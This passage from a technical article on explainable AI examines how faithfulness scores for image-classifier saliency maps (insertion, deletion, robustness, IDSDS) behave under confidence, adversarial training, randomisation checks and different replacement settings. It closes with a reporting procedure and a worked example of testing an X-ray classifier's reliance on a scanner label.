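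Dividing the insertion and deletion scores by the confidence on the full image, as ReX does, removes the first effect. An evaluator can likewise divide the robustness scores by the smallest perturbation that succeeds when the attack can change every pixel. That perturbation is 1 for the first linear classifier and 2 for the second, so after the division both classifiers have the same two scores, 1.08 and 2.60. The corrected Robustness-Sr is the factor by which the perturbation must grow when the attack can change only the marked pixels.

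The correction works perfectly here because the second classifier is a scaled copy of the first. If the three weights were equal, the best single pixel would have a corrected Robustness-Sr of √3, or 1.73, instead of 1.08. The map would be no worse, but the classifier would spread its reliance over more pixels. The correction also assumes that the attack works equally well on both classifiers, but robust training can change that.

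### Twelve networks in 2022

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, measured how strongly confidence affects the scores. They applied nine attribution methods to 12 ImageNet networks: five ordinary, five adversarially trained with the same architectures, and two trained on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed photographs. For each architecture, they used 2,000 photographs that both the ordinary and the robust network classified correctly.

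Robust networks had better deletion scores than ordinary networks for every group of attribution methods, but worse insertion scores. This happened even when the maps were poor or nearly identical. For a photograph of a drumstick, mask optimisation produced bad maps for both versions of ResNet-50. The robust network had the better deletion score, 0.01 against 0.03, and the ordinary network had the better insertion score. For a photograph of a pay phone, the maps for the two versions of GoogLeNet looked alike, but the robust version again had the better deletion score and the worse insertion score.

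Across networks, the Spearman correlation between average confidence and average deletion score was 0.88. The two networks trained on mixed photographs resist perturbations but are as confident as the ordinary ResNet-50 (0.90 and 0.91 against 0.89). Their deletion scores were 0.121 and 0.112, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 0.108 and about twice the robust network's 0.057. This suggests that low confidence, rather than robustness itself, accounts for most of the robust networks' advantage on deletion.

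The published averages can be divided by each network's average confidence, which is 0.89 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the robust one. The corrected scores are:

| Architecture | Insertion, ordinary | Insertion, robust | Deletion, ordinary | Deletion, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.094 | 0.073 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.094 | 0.104 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.121 | 0.102 |
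| DenseNet-161 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.150 | 0.082 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.099 | 0.083 |

The correction reverses the insertion result for all five architectures, so that the robust network scores higher than the ordinary one. Before the correction, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.727 and the robust one 0.496. On deletion, the robust network still does better in four of the five pairs, but its lead for ResNet-50 shrinks from 47% to 16%.

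These corrected scores still don't show that robust networks have more faithful maps. They come from dividing one average by another, which is cruder than correcting the score for each photograph. Also, a network that stays confident when most of a photograph is missing will get a high corrected insertion score with almost any map. Scoring a random ranking on each network would show how much of the difference comes from this tolerance.

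Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using insertion and deletion to compare networks with different confidence. Yet they include both scores when they name ResNet-50 the best architecture, and average confidence in their study ranges from 0.41 to 0.91. They also found that gradient maps matched human-drawn boxes around objects better for robust networks than for ordinary ones, which is evidence of plausibility. They found no such difference for Grad-CAM or for methods that mask the image.

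### Comparing the effects of single patches

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid the problem of confidence by using ranks. One earlier workaround scored only the 250 photographs that a network classified correctly with the most confidence, but they warn that such photographs may not be representative. Their own measure, the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), works as follows:

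1. Fine-tune the classifier on training images, half of which have one random patch blanked out.
2. Delete each patch of a test image in turn, and record how far the raw class score drops.
3. Add up the map's values within each patch.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the drops and these totals, and average it over the images.

Halving all the outputs doesn't change the order of the drops, so the score stays the same. A correct map also scores 1 on both of Edin and colleagues' additive models, despite their different deletion scores.

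IDSDS has other weaknesses. It can't judge how a map ranks pixels within a patch, and it misses redundancy. In the "or" example, deleting any one pixel changes nothing, so there is no order to compare with the map's. If all patches matter almost equally, small errors in the map can scramble their ranks, so a classifier with a few dominant patches is easier to explain by this measure.

The fine-tuning also changes the classifier slightly. In the 2024 tests, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.12% to 76.92% on intact photographs, and from 41.94% to 53.97% on photographs with the most damaging patch deleted from each. Hesse and colleagues consider the fine-tuned network an adequate substitute for the original because its learned features hardly change. However, its response to missing patches, which the test measures, clearly changes.

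### Sparser maps and two kinds of stability

Bhusal and colleagues (March 2026) compared three versions of a classifier on each of three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The first version used ordinary training and the second used adversarial training. The third combined adversarial training with a smoothing block, which blurs the feature maps after an early layer, mixes the channels and adds the result to the original feature maps.

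Their reason for smoothing comes from a one-layer model, f(x) = H(w · x). They prove that when the image changes from x to x′, the plain gradient map changes by at most

max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

where H″ measures how sharply the output curve bends. A network with smaller weights or gentler bends should therefore have more stable maps.

They measured stability in two ways. The first adds noise to the image and compares the two maps by structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two pictures are. Adversarial training improved this on all three datasets, and smoothing improved it further. The second, relative output stability (ROS), also takes the change in the output into account:

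ROS = max ‖(Φ(x) − Φ(x′)) / Φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

Here Φ is the map, z is the list of raw class scores, and the maximum covers nearby images with the same predicted class. The numerator divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's original value, and a small minimum keeps the denominator above zero. A lower ROS is better. These are the results for the plain gradient on 1,000 images per dataset that all three versions classified correctly:

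| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette, Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Imagenette, ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and worsened their ROS on every dataset. Smoothing reversed about two thirds of the worsening on Fashion-MNIST and most of it on Imagenette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper gives the smoothed version's ROS as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another. The ordinary version's score of 4.25 lies between the two, so it is unclear whether smoothing fully restored stability.

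ROS may have worsened without the maps becoming less stable, because adversarial training makes a classifier's output steadier, which reduces the denominator. Suppose an ordinary classifier's map changes by 10% while its raw scores change by 0.5, and a robust classifier's map changes by 6% while its raw scores change by 0.2. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.3, so the robust classifier has the worse ROS even though its map changed less. Sparser maps are also at a disadvantage because many of their values are near zero, where a tiny change is large in relative terms. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would show which of them caused the difference.

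Bhusal and colleagues also checked faithfulness with ROAD, using the average drop in accuracy as the most important pixels are removed. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the drop was 0.42 for the ordinary classifier and 0.49 for both adversarial versions. For the plain gradient on Imagenette, it was 0.13 for the ordinary classifier and the adversarial version without smoothing, and 0.19 for the version with smoothing. Using only images that all three versions classify correctly gives them the same starting accuracy. But a less confident classifier may be correct by only a small margin, so that it starts making mistakes sooner with any map.

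The classifiers with cleaner maps were considerably less accurate. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on Imagenette. With smoothing, accuracy was 80.8% on CIFAR-10 and 66.6% on Imagenette.

In a survey of 65 graduate students, the average agreement with "I trust the model's classification" was 2.02 out of 5 for the ordinary classifiers, 3.08 for the adversarial ones and 3.14 for those with smoothing. The maps made the students trust the last two groups more, even though those classifiers were about ten percentage points less accurate on unperturbed images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the datasets used in the survey.

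### Training the classifier to improve its insertion and deletion scores

ID-ExpO, the method in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), keeps the attribution method fixed and, unlike Ra-NEM and AHA, trains the classifier itself on the scores:

1. Start from a trained classifier and compute a map for a training image.
2. Blend the image with a reference image, using a soft mask for each number of marked pixels. The mask gives pixel i the weight σ(T(a_i − t)), where a_i is its importance, t is the cut-off, σ is a curve rising smoothly from 0 to 1, and T sets how steeply it rises.
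3. Run the classifier on the blends to compute approximate insertion and deletion scores.
4. Adjust the classifier's weights to reduce the usual classification loss plus penalties for a low insertion score, a high deletion score and large map values.

The 2023 experiments used a ResNet-18 on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The maps came from Grad-CAM and LIME, which hides random patches and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. On CIFAR-10 with Grad-CAM, both scores improved for 57.8% of 1,000 test images, compared with 34.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Both scores got worse for 6.9% of the images, compared with 11.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

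Better scores could just mean that the classifier has become easier to score. If training made the classifier in the four-pixel "or" example use only pixel 1, the correct map's deletion score would improve from 0.375 to 0.125, and its insertion score would stay the same. The map is correct both before and after training, so the improvement comes entirely from the simpler classifier.

One result suggests that something similar happened. When the penalties covered only the first 30% of pixels, accuracy was lower than with the other training methods. According to the paper, forcing the classifier to predict from 30% of the image was too restrictive. With 50%, accuracy could stay close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

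The training also adapts the classifier to partly masked images. The paper argues that this makes its results more convincing, because a classifier that handles masking badly can get undeservedly good scores. That is true of deletion, where any drop in the class score helps. On insertion, a classifier adapted to masking has the advantage, because it can recognise the object earlier. This adaptation can't explain the whole result, since it should raise the class score on both curves, whereas ID-ExpO raised the insertion score and lowered the deletion score.

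The paper's main evidence against overfitting is sensitivity-n, which the training did not optimise. The test hides four random patches at a time and measures how well their total importance correlates with the drop in confidence. ID-ExpO improved this correlation on both datasets. Because the patches are random, a good score requires more than ranking the right pixels first. But the test still masks parts of the image and uses the retrained classifier, so a better score could mean either that the map is more accurate or that the patches have simpler, more independent effects on the classifier.

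The paper also compares ID-ExpO with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which had an insertion score of 0.282 with Grad-CAM and 0.456 with LIME. ID-ExpO did much better on insertion and at least as well on deletion. The insertion result is weak evidence that its maps are better, because a less confident network would score lower even with equally good maps. The deletion result is more informative, because low confidence would have improved the robust network's deletion score.

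Retraining a classifier to be easier to explain helps a developer who will deploy it, provided its accuracy holds up, but not someone who needs to explain the classifier already in use. An evaluator could check whether the maps themselves improved by applying Edin and colleagues' correction for the best and worst attainable scores before and after retraining. If the maps are no closer to the best score than before, any gain in their uncorrected scores comes from the change in the classifier.

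## Checking a score and deciding which to report

Which of two attribution methods scores better can depend on the reference value, the smoothness of the maps and the classifier, so an evaluator should test the score itself before using it to choose a method.

### Three tests of reliability

Psychologists cannot observe a trait such as anxiety directly, so they check whether their tests for it give consistent results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied three of these checks to scores for saliency maps, treating each image as a rater that grades several attribution methods:

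1. Inter-rater reliability is high if the score ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next.
2. Inter-method reliability is high if the score rises and falls on the same images whichever method made the maps.
3. Internal consistency is high if two scores that are both meant to measure faithfulness favour the same maps.

The first check uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the disagreement between the rankings from different images and D_e is the disagreement that random rankings would produce. If method A ranks above method B on 80% of a large set of images, the rankings from two images picked at random differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Random rankings would differ 50% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36. Researchers often call ratings unreliable when alpha is below 0.65. To reach that level, the ranking would have to be the same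 on about 90% of the images.

Tomsett and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network on 10,000 images, with four attribution methods and an edge detector. For the first two scores, they replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels and averaged the drop in class probability, starting with the most important pixels for one score (as in deletion) and the least important for the other. The third score was the correlation between the map's values and the drops from replacing single pixels.

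Alpha was highest, at 0.48, when pixels were replaced with the mean colour, starting with the most important. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked low on most images, and to 0.13 with random colours instead of the mean.

The average ranking can be correct even when alpha is low. In the example above, a large sample would establish that A usually scores better, but B would still score better on one new image in five. A low alpha also doesn't necessarily mean the score is flawed, because the more faithful method may really differ from image to image.

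On the second check, the average correlation between methods was 0.47 to 0.67 for removing the most important pixels first, and at most 0.18 for the single-pixel score. On the third, the correlation between the two removal orders ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. These positive values mean that the two orders conflict, because a large drop is good in one and bad in the other. On some images, the prediction score probably drops sharply whichever pixels the test removes. These images could also explain much of the agreement on the second check, so it helps to subtract the score of a random ranking on the same image.

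Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the scores were not measuring the same thing, but present their results as an illustration from one network. Fresz, Loercher and Huber applied the first two checks to a different kind of score in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), a benchmark presented at the FAccT conference. They arranged four photographs in a square, two from a target class and two from other classes. Their precision score is the share of a map's positive importance that falls on the two target photographs.

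For a ResNet50 and eight attribution methods, the alpha for precision was 0.88 when the photographs showed cats and sports cars, 0.71 for random ImageNet classes, and 0.25 for two similar breeds of mountain dog. The score therefore ranked the methods consistently only when the network could easily tell the classes apart. By contrast, some correlations between methods were close to 1 for the dogs, where most maps were poor, but none exceeded 0.6 for the cats and cars.

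High reliability can also have a trivial cause. Another of Fresz and colleagues' scores, sensitivity, is the share of the importance on the target photographs that is positive rather than negative. A method that never assigns negative importance gets a perfect sensitivity wherever it puts the positive importance. On the dogs, the alpha for the same four methods was 0.98 for sensitivity and 0.24 for precision. Fresz and colleagues found that some methods gave far more positive than negative importance, especially on similar classes, so sensitivity was probably a very consistent measure of how much each method tends to assign positive importance.

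### Control maps and randomised classifiers

Evaluators can use control maps to check whether a score consistently measures the wrong thing, a problem that reliability checks cannot detect. This works because evaluators already know that control maps contain no information about the classifier.

A random map's score gives the chance level for the classifier and settings. If a real map does no better, either its ranking is uninformative or the score can't distinguish good rankings from bad ones at these settings. To find out which, an evaluator can remove each region by itself, rank the regions by how much the classifier's output drops, and score that ranking. If that ranking also does no better than chance, the problem is probably the settings, unless the classifier's evidence is redundant.

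**Centred blob or edge map.** *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) notes that a heatmap centred on the face can look compelling without any analysis of the model. Such a map can also score well. In the 2019 tests, the edge detector was among the best methods when the pixels ranked least important were removed first. An edge map ranks flat areas of colour lowest, and replacing a flat area with the mean colour removes little information. If a blob or edge map scores as well as the real maps, the score may depend on position or shape. The control's score may also be justified, because the classifier may actually rely on the centre of the image or on edges.

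**Randomised weights.** In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised. A map that stays the same cannot help a developer debug the classifier, because it would look the same for a broken one.

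For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between signed maps fell to about zero once the top layers were randomized, but the correlation between absolute values stayed high. The method multiplies the gradients by each pixel's distance from the reference value, which keeps the outlines of the photograph visible even when the gradients are meaningless.

Passing this test is weak evidence that a map is faithful. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that maps of pure noise get excellent results, because two noise maps have nothing in common. A faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised, because if the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no choice of weights above them can make that patch matter. Guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient under randomisation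 but better in the paper's occlusion test, so Binder and colleagues advise against ranking methods by the randomisation test.

The outcome also depends on how the evaluator compares the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that its maps before and after randomisation were nearly identical by cosine similarity (0.963), but that their top 10% of regions overlapped by only 0.109, about the chance level of 0.10. Cosine similarity tends to be high for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (1.2, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but different top regions.

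Rank correlation can also mislead. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of a VGG16 left one method's rank correlation at about 1.00, while its structural similarity fell to roughly 0.5. An evaluator should therefore report at least two measures, including the overlap of the top regions.

The evaluator can also use the randomised classifier's map as a control by computing its insertion and deletion scores on the original classifier. If it scores as well as the original classifier's map, a good score does not show that a map reflects anything the classifier learned in training.

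### A breast MRI study with changing verdicts

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) give an example of how the settings can decide the outcome. Their vision transformer classifies three-dimensional breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and it was right on 57% of the 116 test scans. They compared seven types of saliency map, removing patches in steps of 5% and averaging the results over the three classes.

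They replaced patches with black, white or the scan's minimum intensity. They also tried attention masking, which leaves the patch out of the transformer's computation instead of painting over it. These are the deletion scores for a random ranking and four of the methods (lower is better):

| Method | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
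| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black patches, no method clearly beats the random ranking. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, is slightly worse than random with black patches but much better with attention masking. The random ranking's low score with black patches means that the classifier loses confidence whichever patches turn black. A classifier that gave the same three probabilities to every damaged scan would average about 1/3 across the three classes, and all the scores in the black column are close to that.

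Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that first place also switches between Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, a version of attention rollout that uses class gradients. This is much weaker evidence of a problem, because the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap with every replacement. The intervals also overlap when the curve covers only the first 30% of patches, where gradient attention rollout leads by 0.110 to 0.117.

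They prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely and separates the methods more clearly. Clearer separation doesn't prove that the methods are ranked correctly, but ranking patches at random gives nearly equal insertion and deletion scores (0.505 and 0.512), as it should when both metrics use the same replacement.

Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class, whereas ordinary attention rollout makes one map for all classes. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475 and its insertion score from 0.637 to 0.528, both close to chance. Attention rollout scored 0.413 and 0.565, which is worse than the original Grad-CAM but better than the averaged version. The averaged maps also use absolute gradients instead of discarding negative ones, so the loss of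 class information may not be the only cause of the worse scores.

Poolpol and colleagues name two other choices that can affect the result but did not test them. One is the size of the regions. In the 2023 comparison by Stassin and colleagues, rankings depended much less on the replacement when the test removed patches instead of pixels. The other is whether the curve follows the predicted class or the true one. This classifier was wrong on 43% of the test scans, so that choice would change the curve for those scans.

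### What a faithfulness score specifies

The MRI results raise the question of whether one of the settings is correct. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" does not settle this, because a score has to specify three things that the word leaves open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements. They write this as

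Faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν

Here s is the class score, ν is the distribution of comparisons, ω is one comparison, ℓ is the judgement and A is the rule for combining judgements. Three familiar scores fit as follows:

| Score | Comparisons | Judgement | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Images that show only the top k pixels | Class score of the altered image | Weighted average over k |
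| Deletion | Images without the top k pixels | Minus the class score of the altered image | Weighted average over k |
| Infidelity | Randomly perturbed images | Minus the squared error of the change that the map predicts | Average |

In one example, a model with four features has a score of 20. The two features that one explanation ranks highest give a score of 7 on their own, and removing them lowers the model's score by 15. The top two features of another explanation give only 6 on their own, but removing them lowers the score by 19. The first explanation is therefore better on sufficiency and the second on necessity, even though both measurements are correct.

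Shanklin and colleagues therefore choose between scores based on how the explanation will be used. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the risk score but add nothing separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. Splitting a joint effect makes sense for assigning responsibility, but it can hide the error an applicant most needs to find.

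Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is not always better. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice.

### Whether adversarial comparisons fit

Shanklin and colleagues express eight scores in this form, none of which uses an attack. One of their conditions seems to exclude robustness scores. The evaluation may use the image, the map and any reference information fixed in advance, but it must not use the model again to select the altered inputs. An attack does use the model for this, because it follows the classifier's gradients to find the image it tests.

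A robustness score's definition can still meet the condition if the attack is only a way to calculate the score. For Robustness-S̄r, the comparisons can be random changes to the unmarked pixels, drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the model and can produce changes of every size and direction. Here s is the predicted class's lead over its closest rival, so a value below zero means the prediction has changed. Each change is assigned its size if it alters the prediction and infinity if it does not, and the score is the lower limit of these values.

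This version uses the model only to judge the altered images. It also meets the other conditions: the judgement depends on the model only through its scores for the two images, the comparisons depend on the map, and raising one judgement never lowers the result. Because lower is better for Robustness-Sr, the signs are reversed and the combination takes the upper limit. A curve over several counts of marked pixels needs a separate limit for each count before averaging.

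On this reading, a stronger attack estimates the same score more accurately, but changing the norm changes which score is being estimated. If an evaluator instead defines the score as the perturbation size that PGD finds, the condition fails and the score depends on the attack.

### Choosing and reporting a score

An evaluator can turn these points into a procedure:

1. **State the claim.** Name the classifier, the class and the images, and say what should happen if the map is right. "The map shows what matters" is too vague to test.
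2. **Choose the score that tests the claim.** The table below lists the options. A high rank correlation between two scores does not make them interchangeable.
3. **Fix the settings before seeing the results.** For insertion and deletion, these are the region size, step size, replacement, class and output scale. For robustness scores, they are the norm, the attack, the pixel scale and the largest perturbation allowed. Then change one setting at a time to see whether the conclusion holds. If the maps come from an optimisation, include the sweep over regularisation strengths.
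4. **Run the controls.** Score a random map and a centred blob or edge map on the same images, and repeat the attribution method on a classifier with random weights.
5. **Report the results for individual images.** Give the median, the quartiles and the share of images on which each method wins, as well as the average.

| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| The class score depends on the marked pixels (necessity) | Deletion |
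| The marked pixels are enough to support the class score (sufficiency) | Insertion |
| A small change to the marked pixels can alter the prediction (local sensitivity) | Robustness-Sr |
| No small change to the other pixels can alter the prediction (local sufficiency) | Robustness-S̄r |

The fifth step matters because a method can have a reliably better average yet beat the other on only slightly more than half of the images. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.04 on average, and the difference varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.20. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from 0.036 to 0.044, so A's lead is not due to chance. But if the differences follow a normal distribution, A beats B on only 58% of the images, which gives an alpha of about 0.03. Comparing the methods image by image also removes the variation caused by some images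 being fragile under any map.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist that covers many of the same points. It adds some details that authors easily omit, such as whether they clipped, smoothed or took absolute values of the map before displaying it, and how many samples and which random seeds they used. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey advise checking first that both explain the same output at the same level of detail, then comparing their references and approximation errors. An author should report a real disagreement only if all of these match.

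### Testing for reliance on a scanner label

Suppose a hospital suspects that its X-ray classifier detects pneumonia partly from a text label that portable scanners print in one corner of the image. Staff use these scanners for patients who are too ill to move, so the label could predict pneumonia. Grad-CAM highlights the label on some scans.

The claim to test is that, on scans with the label, the predicted probability of pneumonia depends on the label. The evaluator needs deletion for this, because insertion tests whether the label is enough for a diagnosis by itself, and the label may matter without being enough. The most direct test is a single deletion step that covers only the label, since a full deletion curve would also test the ranking of every other region.

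If the label is white text on a black border, replacing it with black removes the text and leaves an ordinary border, while mean grey would leave a box that no scanner produces. The evaluator can repeat the test with the same corner copied from an unlabelled scan, and can record the logit as well as the probability, which may be too close to 1 to show a change.

As a control, the evaluator can cover an equally large part of the border elsewhere to see how much the classifier reacts to any covered area. If the label is always in the same corner, a fixed blob there would do as well as Grad-CAM on labelled scans, so the evaluator should also check whether Grad-CAM leaves that corner unmarked on unlabelled scans. If Grad-CAM still highlights the label after the weights are randomised, the highlight may come from the sharp contrast of the text.

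Suppose that covering the label on 200 scans lowers the probability by 0.02 on most of them but by about 0.35 on 30. The average drop is only 0.07, but the spread shows that the label has a large effect on 15% of the scans. If covering the other part of the border has such an effect on only two scans, the hospital has good evidence that the model relies on the label, and a list of scans to examine.

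The classifier may still use the label even if removing it does not lower the probability. Portable scanners may also produce a characteristic brightness, and either cue may be enough for the prediction. Adding the label to unlabelled scans tests whether it can raise the probability. Robustness-Sr for the label area is less useful, because an attack can change the prediction with a speckle that has nothing to do with the text. The score would at least need to be compared with scores for areas of the same size elsewhere in the scan.

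To check whether Grad-CAM can be trusted on this question, the hospital could train two more classifiers on the same scans. One would learn to recognise the label, and the other would learn to recognise pneumonia with labels added at random. Swapping the labels would confirm which classifier uses them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used a similar design, in which each image contained two objects and separate networks were trained to classify one or the other. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, although guided backpropagation had failed the original randomisation test. If Grad-CAM marks the label for both of the hospital's new classifiers, its highlights are not evidence that a classifier relies on the label, and the hospital should base its conclusion on the scans with the label covered.
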